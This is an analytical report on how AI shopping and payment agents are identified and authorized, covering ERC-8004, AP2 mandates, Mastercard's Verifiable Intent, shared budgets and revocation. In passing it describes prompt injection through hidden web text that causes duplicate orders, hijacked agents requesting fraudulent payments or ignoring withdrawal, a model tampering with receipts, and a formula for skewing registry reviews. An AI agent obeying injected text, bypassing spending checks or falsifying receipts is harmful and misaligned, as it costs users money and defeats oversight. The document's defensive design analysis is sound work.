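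The consortium's paper doesn't set out an architecture, so there is no European equivalent of the finance chief's chain to test. The consortium's approach has the backing of EU law and public authorities, which would be hard for a private credential to match, but a supplier in Brazil or Korea may be unable to read a European credential. GLEIF therefore wants the wallets to accept several identifiers, including its own Legal Entity Identifier, which EU rules already allow as an optional entry. GLEIF also argues that the wallets need a way to delegate authority to an agent without a new official credential each time.

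Consumers might benefit more from the EU's personal identity wallet, since they have no company credentials. *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* (McConvey, 2026) reports that both WE BUILD and the FIDO Alliance see that wallet as part of the foundation for trust in agents.

### An open registry on public blockchains

ERC-8004, a specification for agent registries on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, lets anyone register an agent without approval. It went live on 29 January 2026. Each agent gets a token that its owner can keep in a crypto wallet or transfer to someone else. The token points to a file that describes the agent and its services, and the registry records a payment address. A second registry collects reviews, and a third is supposed to hold independent checks of the agent's work.

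Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and review on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026. They found about 173,000 registered agents. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file that listed at least one service, and some of those services may not work. Of those on Ethereum, 53% had no link to a file, and nearly half came from bulk registrations. They found no working deployment of the third registry.

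The reviews were worse, because one field holds ratings out of five, ratings out of 100 and revenue in dollars, and the registry's summary function takes a plain average of them all. An attacker can move the average of an agent with *n* reviews from *m* to a target *t* by posting one review with the value (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews with an average of 99.9, so a single review of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero. A review typically cost about five cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. The rules forbid owners to review their own agents, but an owner can do so from a second wallet.

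Xiong and colleagues flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as likely fake accounts under common control. Once they removed those accounts' reviews, 78% of rated agents on BNB Smart Chain, 87% on Base and 16% on Ethereum had none left. The specification warns against using a plain average and relies on users to choose which reviewers to trust, but the services that were supposed to rate the reviewers don't exist yet.

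The registry has kept growing. In an updated count, *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) found 530,266 registrations on 16 blockchains by 1 September 2026. Given the May findings, that number is a very poor measure of how many working agents there are. Because the owner can sell the token, a buyer may acquire a good reputation with it.

### Lasting identity or provable authority

According to GLEIF's September 2026 summary, the IETF draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* proposes that an agent have its own identity, access tokens and accountability requirements, with credentials distinct from those of its user and its device. The draft is not an IETF standard, and it is partly intended to find gaps that later standards should fill.

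GLEIF thinks that provable authority matters more in the near term than a permanent identity for the agent. An agent combines a model, instructions, tools and data, often with smaller agents inside it, and any of these can change between two payments. Some agents may exist for only one task. It is therefore hard to say what a permanent identity would refer to. A bank that receives the €400,000 transfer request needs to know that the finance chief allowed it, which doesn't depend on whether the agent is the same one as last week. The argument is convincing for a single payment, though it also suits GLEIF's business.

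Knowing that a customer authorized each payment is less useful when one fault affects many payments. Suppose an update makes a shopping agent order the wrong size, and 400 customers' agents send bad orders to the same shop. Each agent has valid authority from a different customer. If nothing identifies the software they share, the mistakes look unrelated, and the shop can't block the faulty version or tell the provider to fix it.

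The two positions are closer than they first appear. GLEIF's own design gives each agent an identifier that stays the same while the information attached to it changes, and the IETF draft, as GLEIF describes it, does not treat identity as a substitute for permission. For payments, it is probably enough to prove the agent's authority and identify its provider and software version, without giving every running copy a permanent identity. It is harder to prove that the version named in the credential is the one running, and GLEIF lists this as an open problem.

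### What identification reveals

Better identification can mean less privacy. With the customer's consent, an agent that uses Visa's protocol can give a shop her email address, phone number, loyalty number and a reference to her card account. This lets the shop recognize her and fill in the checkout form. But an agent may visit thirty shops to compare prices, and she has no reason to share these details with the twenty-nine where she buys nothing. The October 2025 version of the protocol describes sending them in the web address, which is a poor place for them because servers routinely log the addresses that visitors request.

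*terms.txt* describes a better method for when a site only needs to know that the user is entitled to something. The user's identity provider gives the agent a different pseudonym for each site. A newspaper can see that the agent belongs to a subscriber without learning which one, and two newspapers can't match their records by comparing pseudonyms.

Companies also have secrets to protect. A seller who learns that an agent may spend up to €500,000 has little reason to offer a price of €400,000. GLEIF mentions a cryptographic technique that would let the agent prove its limit is high enough without disclosing the amount. Public blockchains make confidentiality harder. Xiong and colleagues linked payments to registered agents through the payment addresses in the registry, and a competitor could do the same.

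### Small and open-source agents

A list of approved agents helps the agents on it and may shut out others. According to Catena, merchants block agents by default when there are no common standards for identity. A merchant could easily make an exception for every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard, and a busy merchant might never add exceptions for other agents.

Anyone can download an open-source agent, so the developer can't put a secret key in it without giving that key to everyone. Each person who runs the agent needs their own key, and under Visa's model somebody would have to register it. Web Bot Auth is more open, since users could publish their keys on their own websites. The signature would be valid, but a shop that has never heard of the user's website would have no particular reason to trust it.

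ERC-8004 lets anyone register an agent for almost nothing. *Web3 x AI Agents* points out that an entry means little if it costs little to create. A high fee would make entries more meaningful, but it would also exclude hobbyists.

Vouching for the user may be more practical than vouching for her software. A bank or identity provider that already knows her could issue a credential for use with any agent, including one she wrote herself. Visa may be moving partly in this direction. In November 2026 it launched a new version of Visa CLI, its wallet for agents, and PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026) reports that it relies on payment credentials for verification. If a working card is enough for a shop to accept an agent, small developers will find it much easier to compete, but the shop will still know very little about the agent's software.

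## Recording what the user authorized

A ticket seller may recognize an agent and know whose it is without knowing what that person allowed it to buy. AP2 records this permission in mandates, which version 0.2 (April 2026) divides into one for the goods and one for the money. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a draft specification with much the same purpose, ties the permission more firmly to the cardholder. Both produce good evidence of what a user signed, though that doesn't always match what the user wanted.

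### Two mandates, a signed basket and two receipts

Under AP2, the merchant has to sign its offer before anyone can approve a final purchase. The offer is a data file called the checkout, which contains the goods, prices and terms. Because the file is signed, the merchant can't later claim to have offered something else. AP2 doesn't specify what the file contains, but the sample in its documentation has a product ID, a price, a total, and the shop's shipping and return policies.

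The closed form of the AP2 Checkout Mandate contains this signed file and its hash. The AP2 Payment Mandate contains the same hash, the payee, the amount and the means of payment, but no description of the goods. A thief who steals a Payment Mandate can't use it for a different basket, because the hashes wouldn't match.

Each mandate has a closed form, which approves one specific purchase, and an open form, which sets limits on a future one. The firms that check a purchase always receive closed mandates. If the user wasn't there to approve the purchase, the firms also receive the open mandates she signed earlier.

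Two receipts complete the record. The merchant signs a Checkout Receipt when it accepts or refuses the order, and its payment processor signs a Payment Receipt. Three matches connect the four documents:

- The hash in the Checkout Mandate equals the transaction ID in the Payment Mandate.
- The reference in the Checkout Receipt equals the hash of the closed Checkout Mandate.
- The reference in the Payment Receipt equals the hash of the closed Payment Mandate.

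### The older Intent and Cart Mandates

Many descriptions of AP2 still use the terms of version 0.1, which Google announced in September 2025. Bernstein's *Verifiable spending mandates*, a page from a software project, for example, presents "Intent Mandate" and "Cart Mandate" as AP2's terms. The documentation of FARIGATE, a program that checks agents' mandates, warns users that version 0.2 is different.

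| Version 0.1 | Purpose | Closest equivalent in version 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Mandate | The user's approval of a final basket and its payment | Closed Checkout Mandate and closed Payment Mandate |
| Intent Mandate | The user's approval of a purchase in her absence | Open Checkout Mandate and open Payment Mandate |
| Payment Mandate | A signal to the card network and issuer that an agent was involved | No direct equivalent; the new Payment Mandate authorizes the payment itself |

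"Payment Mandate" is the most confusing of these names because it is still used but has a new meaning. In AP2 version 0.1, this mandate always had to show that an agent was involved and whether the user was present. The version 0.2 mandate has no field for either, although a firm that receives an open mandate can tell that the user was absent. Version 0.1 also left full support for purchases in the user's absence to a later release, and version 0.2 sets out the procedure for them.

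### A concert ticket with the user watching

Suppose a woman wants one concert ticket and will pay at most $150. She has her phone in her hand when the sale opens. Her agent finds a seat in Block 104 for $120 plus an $18 fee, and the ticket seller signs a checkout for $138.

The agent drafts two closed mandates and sends them to a trusted surface, in this case her bank's app. The app shows her the seat and the total, scans her fingerprint, and signs both mandates with her key.

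| | Closed Checkout Mandate | Closed Payment Mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Type | `mandate.checkout.1` | `mandate.payment.1` |
| Goods | The signed checkout: Block 104, row F, seat 12, no refunds | None |
| Link between the two | Hash of the checkout | The same hash, as the transaction ID |
| Payee | Inside the checkout | The ticket seller |
| Amount | Inside the checkout | 13,800 cents, US dollars |
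| Means of payment | None | Her card, with an ID and the last four digits |
| Optional fields | Creation and expiry times | Creation and expiry times, payment date, risk data, bank-payment provider |
| Signature | Hers | Hers |

Her wallet, which AP2 calls the credential provider, receives the Payment Mandate and verifies her signature. It doesn't need to check any limits because she approved the exact amount. It then releases a payment token, and the agent gives the seller the token and the Checkout Mandate.

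The seller also verifies her signature, then hashes its latest checkout and compares the result with the hash in the mandate. If the fee has gone up since she approved the order, the hashes differ and the seller must refuse. Finally, the processor confirms that the payment belongs to this checkout by comparing the transaction ID with the hash it gets from the seller.

Her $150 limit doesn't appear anywhere in these documents. She applied it herself when she looked at the total.

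### The same ticket with the user absent

Now suppose the sale opens at ten on Friday morning, when she will be in a meeting. On Thursday evening the agent drafts two open mandates, and she approves them in her bank's app. They contain the following:

| Open Checkout Mandate | Open Payment Mandate |
|---|---|
| One standard ticket in Block 103, 104 or 105, each with its product ID | An amount from 0 to 15,000 cents, US dollars |
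| Seller: the venue or one reseller | Payee: the venue or the same reseller |
| | Her card, and Friday as the payment date |
| | A hash of the open Checkout Mandate, so that the permission to pay applies only to this task |
| The agent's public key | The agent's public key |
| Expiry at noon on Friday | Expiry at noon on Friday |

Her key signs both. On Friday the agent gets the venue's signed checkout for $138, writes the two closed mandates and signs them with its own secret key. The checks are now more demanding:

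| Who checks | What it receives | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Wallet | Open and closed Payment Mandates | Her signature on the open mandate; the agent's signature with the public key she approved; 13,800 cents with the 15,000 limit; the currency, payee, card and date with those she allowed |
| Ticket seller | Open and closed Checkout Mandates, and the token | Both signatures; the hash with that of its own checkout; the ticket's ID and quantity with her list; its own name with the sellers she allowed |
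| Processor | Both Payment Mandates inside the token, and two hashes from the seller | The transaction ID with the hash of the checkout; the permission to pay with the hash of the open Checkout Mandate |

AP2 tells the wallet to test every limit in the Payment Mandate, but the sample procedure leaves a small gap by sending the hash of the open Checkout Mandate only to the processor. The wallet therefore can't confirm that the permission to pay belongs to the ticket task, and it releases the token before anyone has confirmed this.

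The Checkout Mandate has no field for a maximum price, so it doesn't reveal her $150 limit to the seller. A seller that processes its own payments would still see the limit in the open Payment Mandate, but only after signing a price of $138. It could remember the limit for next time.

Comparing the basket with her list is easy for one ticket and harder for several. Suppose she wants a ticket for herself in Block 103 or 104 and one for a friend in Block 104 or 105, and the agent finds one in 103 and one in 104. A simple program might assign the Block 104 ticket to her, find nothing suitable for the friend, and wrongly refuse the order. AP2 suggests treating the comparison as a maximum-flow problem, a standard calculation of how much can pass through a network of pipes. Each request supplies as many units as she wants, each product in the basket absorbs as many units as the basket contains,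 and a pipe connects a request to every product that would satisfy it. The order passes if

maximum flow = items requested = items in the basket.

In this example all three are 2. The last part of the equation keeps out extras. If a $9 parking pass is added to her original one-ticket order, the $147 total is within her limit, but the seller must refuse because the basket has two items and she asked for one.

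A firm that doesn't recognize a type of limit must treat the test as failed. It can return an `unresolved_constraint` error, which gives the agent a reason to ask the user to come back and approve the final basket in person.

### Keys, expiry dates and hidden alternatives

A leaked open mandate is more dangerous than a leaked closed one because it isn't yet tied to a particular purchase, so AP2 requires it to contain the agent's public key. Someone who copies the mandate can read it but can't produce the signature that a closed mandate needs. Each closed mandate also contains a hash of the open mandate behind it, which prevents the agent from pairing a purchase with an older, more permissive mandate.

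AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish its task, and the open mandates in its examples last for an hour. A few hours are enough for a ticket sale, but an instruction to buy shoes when the price drops may have to last for weeks, which gives a thief who has the agent's secret key just as long to use it. AP2 doesn't require an expiry time, so an open mandate without one is still valid.

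*Selective disclosure* lets the agent show each firm only part of what the user signed. AP2 does this with a format called SD-JWT. In the ticket example, the signed list has a hash in place of each seller's name, computed from the name and a random value called a salt. On Friday the agent gives the venue its own name and salt. The venue computes the hash, finds it on the signed list, and knows that the user allowed it to sell to her. It doesn't learn that she would also have bought from the reseller or sat in Block 105. Without the salts, the venue could hash its competitors' names and see which ones match.

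Hiding a seller is safe because it only removes one of the agent's options. Hiding the $150 limit would remove a restriction, and AP2's field tables don't mark the amount as something the agent may hide. Anyone who adds a new type of limit has to specify which parts the agent can hide, and should consider whether hiding each part would remove an option or a restriction.

The hash of the checkout needs similar protection, because the wallet and the card network see it but aren't supposed to learn what she bought. A concert hall sells a limited range of tickets at known prices, so a wallet provider could hash the likely baskets and look for a match with hers. AP2 prevents this by including the merchant's signature in the data that the merchant hashes. ECDSA, the signature method that AP2 gives as an example, normally uses a fresh random number each time, so two identical baskets produce different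 signatures and different hashes.

A deterministic method such as Ed25519 always produces the same signature for the same basket. The wallet provider could then request likely baskets from the seller, hash the responses, and find a match. AP2's core text therefore rules out deterministic signatures for the checkout, but its security notes allow them if the merchant adds a salt to the checkout. Merchants also need to check their software, because a common variant of ECDSA derives its "random" number from the message and is deterministic too.

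Other details of version 0.2 don't agree with each other either. Software must match a mandate's type exactly, including the version number at the end, but the documentation gives the closed Checkout Mandate's type as `mandate.checkout.1` in one place and `mandate.checkout` in another. It defines a price limit in whole cents but shows an example with a maximum of 100.50. A program that read this number as cents would limit the purchase to about one dollar. The rules for checking a chain of mandates also depend on Delegate SD-JWT, which is one person's draft.

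Even the format for credentials based on SD-JWT is unfinished. *SD-JWT-based Verifiable Digital Credentials (SD-JWT VC)* (Terbu, Fett and Campbell, 2026), which describes it, is an IETF draft from July.

### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google and published it on 5 March 2026. It is still a draft, version 0.1. It records a purchase in up to three layers of signed data, and each layer contains the public key used to check the signature on the next.

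| Layer | Who signs | What it would contain for the concert ticket | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The credential provider | Her email address, the last four digits of her card, the card network, and her device's public key | About a year |
| 2, user present | Her device | The final checkout and payment | About 15 minutes |
| 2, user absent | Her device | Limits on the ticket and the payment, and the agent's public key | 24 hours to 30 days |
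| 3, only if the user is absent | The agent | The payment details for the card network, and the checkout for the ticket seller | About 5 minutes |

Both halves of layer 3 contain the same hash of the checkout, so someone can match them later. Layer 2 must name the same agent key for the goods and for the payment. Otherwise, one agent could choose the ticket and another could pay for it.

The limits closely resemble AP2's. Borthwick, who is writing a proposed extension, lists allowed merchants and line items for checkout. The payment limits cover allowed payees, amounts, budgets, repeat payments, and a reference that ties the payment to its task. Mastercard separates limits that software can enforce, such as the amount, payee and merchant, from descriptive fields such as the product's name, brand, color and size. The descriptive fields are informational, so a shirt in the wrong color could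 pass every automatic check.

AP2 and Verifiable Intent are more similar than Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, makes them sound. Kaushik describes AP2 as setting out what the user allowed and Verifiable Intent as proving it, but AP2's mandates are already signed evidence. The two designs also share a data format, a hash that links goods to payment, and an agent key inside the user's permission. An AP2 purchase backed by a credential from the user's bank has nearly the same three layers as Verifiable Intent.

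Mastercard's Verifiable Intent differs from AP2 mainly by being stricter. AP2 lets the agent provider sign for the user, whereas Verifiable Intent always requires the user's own device to sign. Layer 1 connects that device to the user's card, so the issuer can trace the permission to its cardholder without trusting the agent provider. The payment half of layer 3 is addressed to the card network, while AP2 treats the network's participation as optional. Verifiable Intent can also work with protocols other than AP2.

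Mastercard's permission lifetimes fit the ticket example less well. The ticket permission only has to last from Thursday evening until Friday noon, but it would stay open for at least a day. The 30-day maximum is a sensible safeguard for a shopper who is waiting weeks for a price to fall.

Mastercard has started to ask merchants to test for these credentials. Its merchant guide, *Preparing for Agentic Commerce*, includes validation of all three layers in its tests for the most advanced type of integration. The test applies only to merchants in Agent Pay, Mastercard's program for agent payments. The guide doesn't say how many live purchases use Verifiable Intent. Like AP2, the Verifiable Intent specification does not cover how to resolve disputes.

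### Does a mandate prove intent?

An agent has to infer something before the user can sign anything, so two claims about verifiable intent go too far. In *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, Fourez (2026), Mastercard's chief digital officer, asks how anyone can know that an agent is "doing exactly what we asked", and answers that Verifiable Intent "captures the consumer's specific instructions". The other claim is one of AP2's principles, "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action".

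Suppose she tells her agent, "Get me a good seat for Saturday, no more than $150." The agent reads reviews of the hall, decides that Blocks 103 to 105 are good, and puts their product IDs in the open mandate. She signs it, though the block numbers mean little to her because she has never been to this hall. Her seat on Saturday turns out to be behind a pillar.

All the signatures are valid, the hashes match, and the price was under the limit. The record proves that someone used her key to authorize a ticket in Block 104, but not that Block 104 was a reasonable reading of "a good seat". The record might even count against her in a dispute, because she signed a document that contains the block number.

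AP2 acknowledges part of this problem. The specification doesn't cover how the agent interprets the task before drafting a mandate, but the documentation requires the agent to state its understanding of the request and get the user's approval before acting in her absence. Version 0.1 recorded that understanding in ordinary language in a field called Prompt Playback. Version 0.2's field tables no longer include this field.

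Prompt Playback was never very useful at the checkout, because a program can't reliably tell whether a basket matches a sentence. But in a dispute, the bank could have used it to see that she had asked for a good seat, not specifically for Block 104. Keeping it would have been better, ideally with her exact words next to the agent's version.

Some wishes do translate well into fields:

| What she might ask for | Field in AP2 version 0.2 | What the field doesn't settle |
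|---|---|---|
| "At most $150" | Amount range | Charges outside this payment, such as a fee from her own bank |
| "Only from the venue" | Allowed merchants and payees | Whether the agent found the venue's real shop |
| "Buy it on Friday" | Payment date | Nothing important |
| "The Saturday show" | None of its own; the product ID has to identify the show | What happens if the show moves to Sunday |
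| "Block 104" | Product ID | Whether the seller gives each block its own ID |
| "Refundable" | None | Which refund terms would be acceptable |
| "A good seat" | None | What she means by good |

On the checkout side, the record relies almost entirely on the product ID to identify what the user authorized. In AP2's example, the ID for a pair of sneakers includes women's size 9, so the seller's software can detect the wrong size. This works when the seller already has an ID for exactly what the user wants. AP2's scenario of concert tickets bought "as soon as they become available" is harder, because the seller may not have published any IDs when the user signs. According to the documentation, a merchant can ask the user to come back if her request isn't for a specific product, but that won't help much if the tickets sell out in a few minutes.

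The ID can also be wrong. Each entry on the list has an ID and a title, but AP2's test compares only the IDs. If the agent puts the title "Block 104" next to the ID for Block 412, her screen may show Block 104, which she wants, while the seller's software accepts Block 412. She wouldn't have this problem if she were watching the purchase, because she would then be approving a checkout that came from the seller.

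A correct field can go out of date. The concert might move to another hall after she signs, while the old product ID remains valid. According to Borthwick, the existing limits authorize the agent's action but don't tie it to conditions at the time of purchase. Version 02 of his draft, dated 27 August 2026, proposes limits that depend on outside conditions, including whether the source of funds has money in it. The draft is an individual's proposal, and neither AP2 nor Verifiable Intent includes these limits.

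AP2 lets others define new limits if they supply a unique name, a data format and a method for testing them. A ticketing group could define a maximum distance from the stage, such as 30 meters, which a program could check if sellers published the distance for every seat. But a seat within that distance isn't necessarily a good one, and a seller that hasn't added the new limit would have to refuse the order or call the user back. This will happen more often as the user sets more limits.

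Open mandates are still an improvement. Without one, an agent can interpret the request at the moment of payment, when the user has no chance to object. An open mandate makes the agent commit to an interpretation in advance, which the user can correct before she signs. After that, the agent can't switch to an unlisted seller or spend more than $150 without failing a check. Mastercard describes converting delegated intent into enforceable limits as "the decisive challenge", but its specification leaves that step to the agent and protects only the resulting limits.

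### What version 0.2 leaves out

AP2 has no procedure for one agent to pass a mandate to another. Suppose a user's general assistant uses a specialist ticket agent. The open mandate contains the assistant's public key, so the specialist can find a seat but can't sign for the purchase. The assistant shouldn't share its secret key, because the specialist could then use every other mandate tied to that key. According to AP2, the protocol could support delegation in principle, but delegation is out of scope for the current version.

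The specification is also incomplete on disputes. It does explain how to test the evidence. An investigator verifies the signatures and limits again, recomputes the hash of the checkout, and confirms that each receipt belongs to its mandate. If everything matches, the documents are genuine and describe the same purchase. Three practical matters remain open:

- **Retention:** AP2 doesn't specify how long anyone has to keep the mandates and receipts. Whoever keeps them must store the exact encoded text, including the salts and names that the agent revealed, because a reformatted copy would produce a different hash.
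- **Retrieval:** there is no standard way to request a Checkout Mandate from the agent or the merchant. AP2 suggests that a later version could use the transaction ID to look it up. EMVCo's draft Intent Services, as PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* describes them, would be another route.
- **Use:** AP2 expects a card network to compare the signed mandate with the customer's complaint, but doesn't specify what the network should conclude from it.

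AP2 leaves several other tasks to the firms that implement it or to other protocols, including issuing the user a credential, choosing which stored mandate fits a purchase, and deciding which agents a merchant will accept. An agent should let its user manage her active mandates, but AP2 doesn't cover how an outside approval screen, such as her bank's app, would let her do this.

Selective disclosure makes retrieval more important. The venue's copy of the open mandate shows only that she approved Block 104 and the venue as a seller. If she wants to show her bank the full list of seats and sellers she approved, she may have to get it from the provider of the agent she is complaining about.

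## Keeping track of budgets, repeat purchases and withdrawn permission

A mandate stays the same after the user signs it, but each purchase changes what the agent may still do. This hardly matters for a single concert ticket, because the agent's job ends once it buys the ticket. If the user allows $300 of groceries a month, someone has to track how much the agent has spent and notice if the user withdraws permission.

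### Two orders at the same moment

Suppose a shopper lets her agent spend up to $300 on groceries in December at any of several shops. The agent sends $180 orders to two grocers within the same second. Hidden text on a web page may have caused this, or two copies of the agent may each have tried to restock the same empty fridge. Each order is below $300 and has valid signatures, but together they total $360.

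AP2 version 0.2 has two limits that look alike. An *amount range* applies to each payment separately, so both orders would pass a $300 maximum. A *budget* applies to all payments under the same mandate, and a payment passes only if

earlier payments + this payment ≤ budget.

The second order would bring the total to $180 + $180 = $360, which is over the $300 limit, so the firm checking it has to refuse. But the firm can only calculate this total if it knows about the first order.

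Whether anyone knows depends on how many credential providers, or wallets, are involved. The table's first case has one wallet with one card, and the second has two wallets with cards from different banks.

| Who could notice? | One wallet | Two wallets |
|---|---|---|
| Either grocer | No, it sees only its own order | No |
| A grocer's payment processor | Only if both grocers use it | Only if both grocers use it |
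| The wallet | Yes, if it keeps a running total | No, each wallet counts $180 |
| The card network | Yes, if it receives the mandates and keeps a total | Only if both cards are on its network |
| The issuer | It sees $360 of charges but not the $300 limit | No, each bank sees one charge |
| The agent provider | Yes | Yes |

Even a single wallet can exceed a budget if it handles two $180 requests in parallel, because both may read a spending total of zero before either adds its $180. To prevent this, the wallet has to check and update the total in one step, and count the money when it releases the payment token, not when the payment completes. If the payment then fails, the wallet can restore the $180.

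Software from the payments company Dakota can look up how much of a mandate's budget remains. Dakota's documentation warns developers that the result is "ADVISORY, not a reservation", because another payment may use up the money before theirs goes out. The software makes the final check when the payment goes out, and refuses the payment if the spending data is incomplete.

If a shopper uses two wallets, neither can enforce a shared budget on its own. This could easily happen, because AP2 lets a mandate list several means of payment. The simplest solution is to allow only one wallet per budget. The shopper could also give each wallet $150, but then both would decline a $180 order even if she hadn't spent anything. Each shop could instead sign a running total for the agent to carry to the next shop, but simultaneous orders could still exceed the budget, since both would start from a total of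 zero. The running total would also show each shop what she had spent elsewhere.

Some software, such as FARIGATE, doesn't keep count yet. It records AP2's budget and repeat-purchase limits as evidence, but enforcement is still on its roadmap. Agents also must not be able to bypass the counter. A wallet that tracks spending correctly can't enforce a budget if the agent can also pay directly with the card number. The discussion of *ERC-8312*, a proposal for limiting what agents do on Ethereum, distinguishes the meter that rejects excess spending from the mechanism that forces payments through it.

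### What "a month" means in AP2

AP2's budget field has an amount and a currency but no period. A separate field sets how often the agent may pay, from daily to annually, or on demand. "Monthly" doesn't work for weekly groceries because it requires payments to be about a month apart, so the second week's payment would fail. To set a budget of $300 a month, the shopper needs an on-demand mandate for $300 that ends on 31 December, and another for January. She could sign twelve in advance, each with its own dates, but anyone who stole the agent's key would then have a year's worth of permissions.

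AP2's sample budget has the same mismatch between dollars and cents as its sample price limit. Its maximum number of payments is also ambiguous. A payment passes if the maximum is "greater than or equal to the current occurrences", so a limit of 12 allows 13 payments if that count excludes the one being checked.

Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question* (2026) gives two examples of repeat purchases where the agent, not the merchant, decides when to buy. One customer wants the agent to buy dog food whenever she runs low, for at most $80 a month. Another wants it to renew software subscriptions unless the price rises by more than 10%.

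The second instruction could reasonably mean two things. For a $100 subscription, it could set a fixed ceiling of $110, which fits AP2's amount range. It could also allow 10% above the last price paid, so the agent could pay $110, then $121, then $133.10 at successive renewals. A firm can check the fixed ceiling from the mandate alone, but to check a limit based on the last price, it also has to know what the customer last paid.

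### Waiting for a rejection

AP2 forbids an agent from reusing an open mandate before a rejection arrives, which would prevent the double order if the agent followed the rule. The agent would send the first $180 order and wait, and could try the other only if the grocer refused the first. This works even with two wallets, because the agent knows about both orders.

The rule still works only if the agent follows it. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* requires the agent's software to protect receipts from tampering by its own language model, so that the model can't change an acceptance into a rejection. This protection helps if ordinary program code controls the signing key and refuses to sign a second order while the first is pending, but not if the agent provider is dishonest or a thief has the key. Other firms may cancel tokens they have already issued, but they don't have to.

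Read literally, the rule also forbids repeat purchases. If the first grocery order succeeds, the agent never gets a rejection, so it can never use the mandate again. AP2's *Agent Authorization* instead has the agent store the receipt after a success and reduce the scope of the open mandate, "often preventing future presentations entirely". The sensible reading is that the agent must wait for a success or a rejection, then deduct anything it spent.

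However, only the agent's own records show that deduction. The agent can't change a document that the user signed, so the mandate still shows the full $300 to any wallet that receives it for the first time. The rule also sets no limit on how long the agent should wait for a receipt. If one never arrives, an agent that keeps waiting would have to stop buying groceries, and one that goes ahead might pay twice.

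### EMVCo's proposal for a shared record

EMVCo announced its work on agent payments in November 2025 (EMVCo, 2025). Its September 2026 draft, *EMV Agentic Payments – Framework for Specifications*, would keep the running count of purchases and spending outside the agent. The draft focuses on cases where permission for card payments has to last, such as recurring purchases, cumulative budgets and events after a sale. These may need a shared "state" that persists across firms and purchases (EMVCo, 2026).

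The draft proposes "Intent Services", which authorized firms could use to register, reference, retrieve and manage what a consumer has allowed. It outlines the roles of the participants and the data fields for each permission and its current status. For the grocery budget, the four operations might work like this:

- **Register:** the shopper's wallet records that her agent may spend $300 on groceries in December.
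- **Reference:** each payment carries a pointer to that record.
- **Retrieve:** her bank follows the pointer and sees what she allowed and how much is left.
- **Manage:** a participant updates the total after a purchase, or marks the permission as withdrawn.

EMVCo's Clinton Allen presents Intent Services as an addition to signed evidence such as Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. The signatures would still prove what the shopper approved, and the shared record would show what has happened since.

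This might not stop the two $180 orders. If the service only stores information, a point EMVCo's announcement leaves open, two banks could both retrieve a total of zero and both approve. To prevent that, the service would have to reserve $180 for the first order before answering the second bank. It would also need a rule for refunds. AP2's budget test adds each approved payment to the total but has no step for subtracting a refund, so a shopper who returned $180 of groceries would still have only $120 left. EMVCo includes events after the purchase, which suggests that it has noticed this kind of problem.

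The comment period is over, but in its announcement EMVCo gave no date for a final version and described the framework as a foundation for *potential* specifications. PYMNTS notes that no firm has to adopt Intent Services yet.

### What a shared record would cost

If Intent Services went down, participants would have to either refuse every payment that depends on a budget or approve payments without checking the budget. A small offline allowance would be a reasonable compromise. If two banks could each approve up to $20 during an outage, the shopper would overspend by at most $40.

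Protecting privacy is harder. AP2 tries to prevent the wallet from learning what the user bought, but a shared record could still reveal her spending across wallets and shops, even without the contents of each basket. Keeping a total requires only an identifier for the permission, the amount and its status. Settling a dispute requires more information, and the easiest way to provide it is to store everything in one place. GLEIF wants disputes to be settled using a minimal record of who verified what, and warns against letting that record become a "surveillance artifact".

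Each check would also add a request to a payment that already passes through several firms. This is probably acceptable for groceries, since issuers already look up the customer's available funds before approving a card payment. It would be a bigger burden for software that buys data hundreds of times an hour.

The card networks that own EMVCo would shape the rules for who can read or change the record, even if others ran the service. The draft covers only cards, so if an agent could also spend a $300 budget by bank transfer or in stablecoins, the record would miss those payments.

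A shopper with one card may not need a shared service to track her budget, because her issuer sees every charge and could keep the total itself if it received the mandate. A shared service is more useful when a budget covers cards from several banks, because no single bank can calculate the total.

### Fixed permission and changing facts

GLEIF distinguishes the mandate document from the mandate's state. The document specifies who may act and within what limits. It doesn't change, so a firm can keep a copy. The state can change between any two payments, and includes how much of a limit the agent has used and whether the permission is still in force. Card issuers already check one kind of state, the available funds. GLEIF argues that they also need to check an agent's authority, and on open payment rails no single firm holds that information.

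For a company that lets an agent pay its suppliers, the division between the mandate and the runtime policy check might look like this:

| Fixed when the company signs | Checked at each payment |
|---|---|
| The agent may pay approved suppliers | The supplier isn't on a sanctions list today |
| At most €50,000 per payment and €200,000 a month | This month's total is still below €200,000 |
| Valid until the end of March | The company hasn't withdrawn permission |
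| Only for goods delivered | Someone has confirmed the delivery |

At GLEIF's workshop, Marija Vlajković of the World Bank similarly distinguished stable authorities from policies that keep changing. Putting every policy into the mandate would be impractical because the company would need a new mandate whenever a sanctions list or a budget changed.

GLEIF's proposed pilot checks the agent's mandate late in the process. The agent first compares the invoice with the purchase order, confirms delivery and prepares the payment. It then submits its credentials, and a policy engine tests the mandate, the supplier, the limits and the sanctions lists. The payment rail moves the money only if everything passes, and a signed record then goes into the log.

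Here too, the agent must not be able to skip the check. GLEIF's paper describes a design from Terminal 3, the security company that contributed to the paper. Any AI model can plan a payment, but only a separate program on protected hardware holds the credentials and signs the payment. A hijacked model can send that program a request to pay a fraudster but can't make the payment itself. The design seems sound as long as the program's rules and data are correct, though GLEIF reports no test results for it.

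GLEIF thinks large companies can more realistically run the check themselves since 19 May 2026, when Anthropic announced a way for a company to run an agent's tools on its own systems while Anthropic hosts the rest of the agent. Whoever runs the check also pays for it. The extra cost is small compared with a typical bank payment, but a rail that carries tiny payments has to spread it over a very large number of them.

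### Taking permission back

Suppose the shopper decides on 10 December that she no longer wants the agent to buy groceries. She can tell it to delete the mandate, but a hijacked agent may ignore the instruction, and the signatures on any other copy remain valid until the mandate expires. Neither AP2's specification nor its authorization model includes a procedure for withdrawing a mandate, so the main protection is the short lifetime recommended for mandates.

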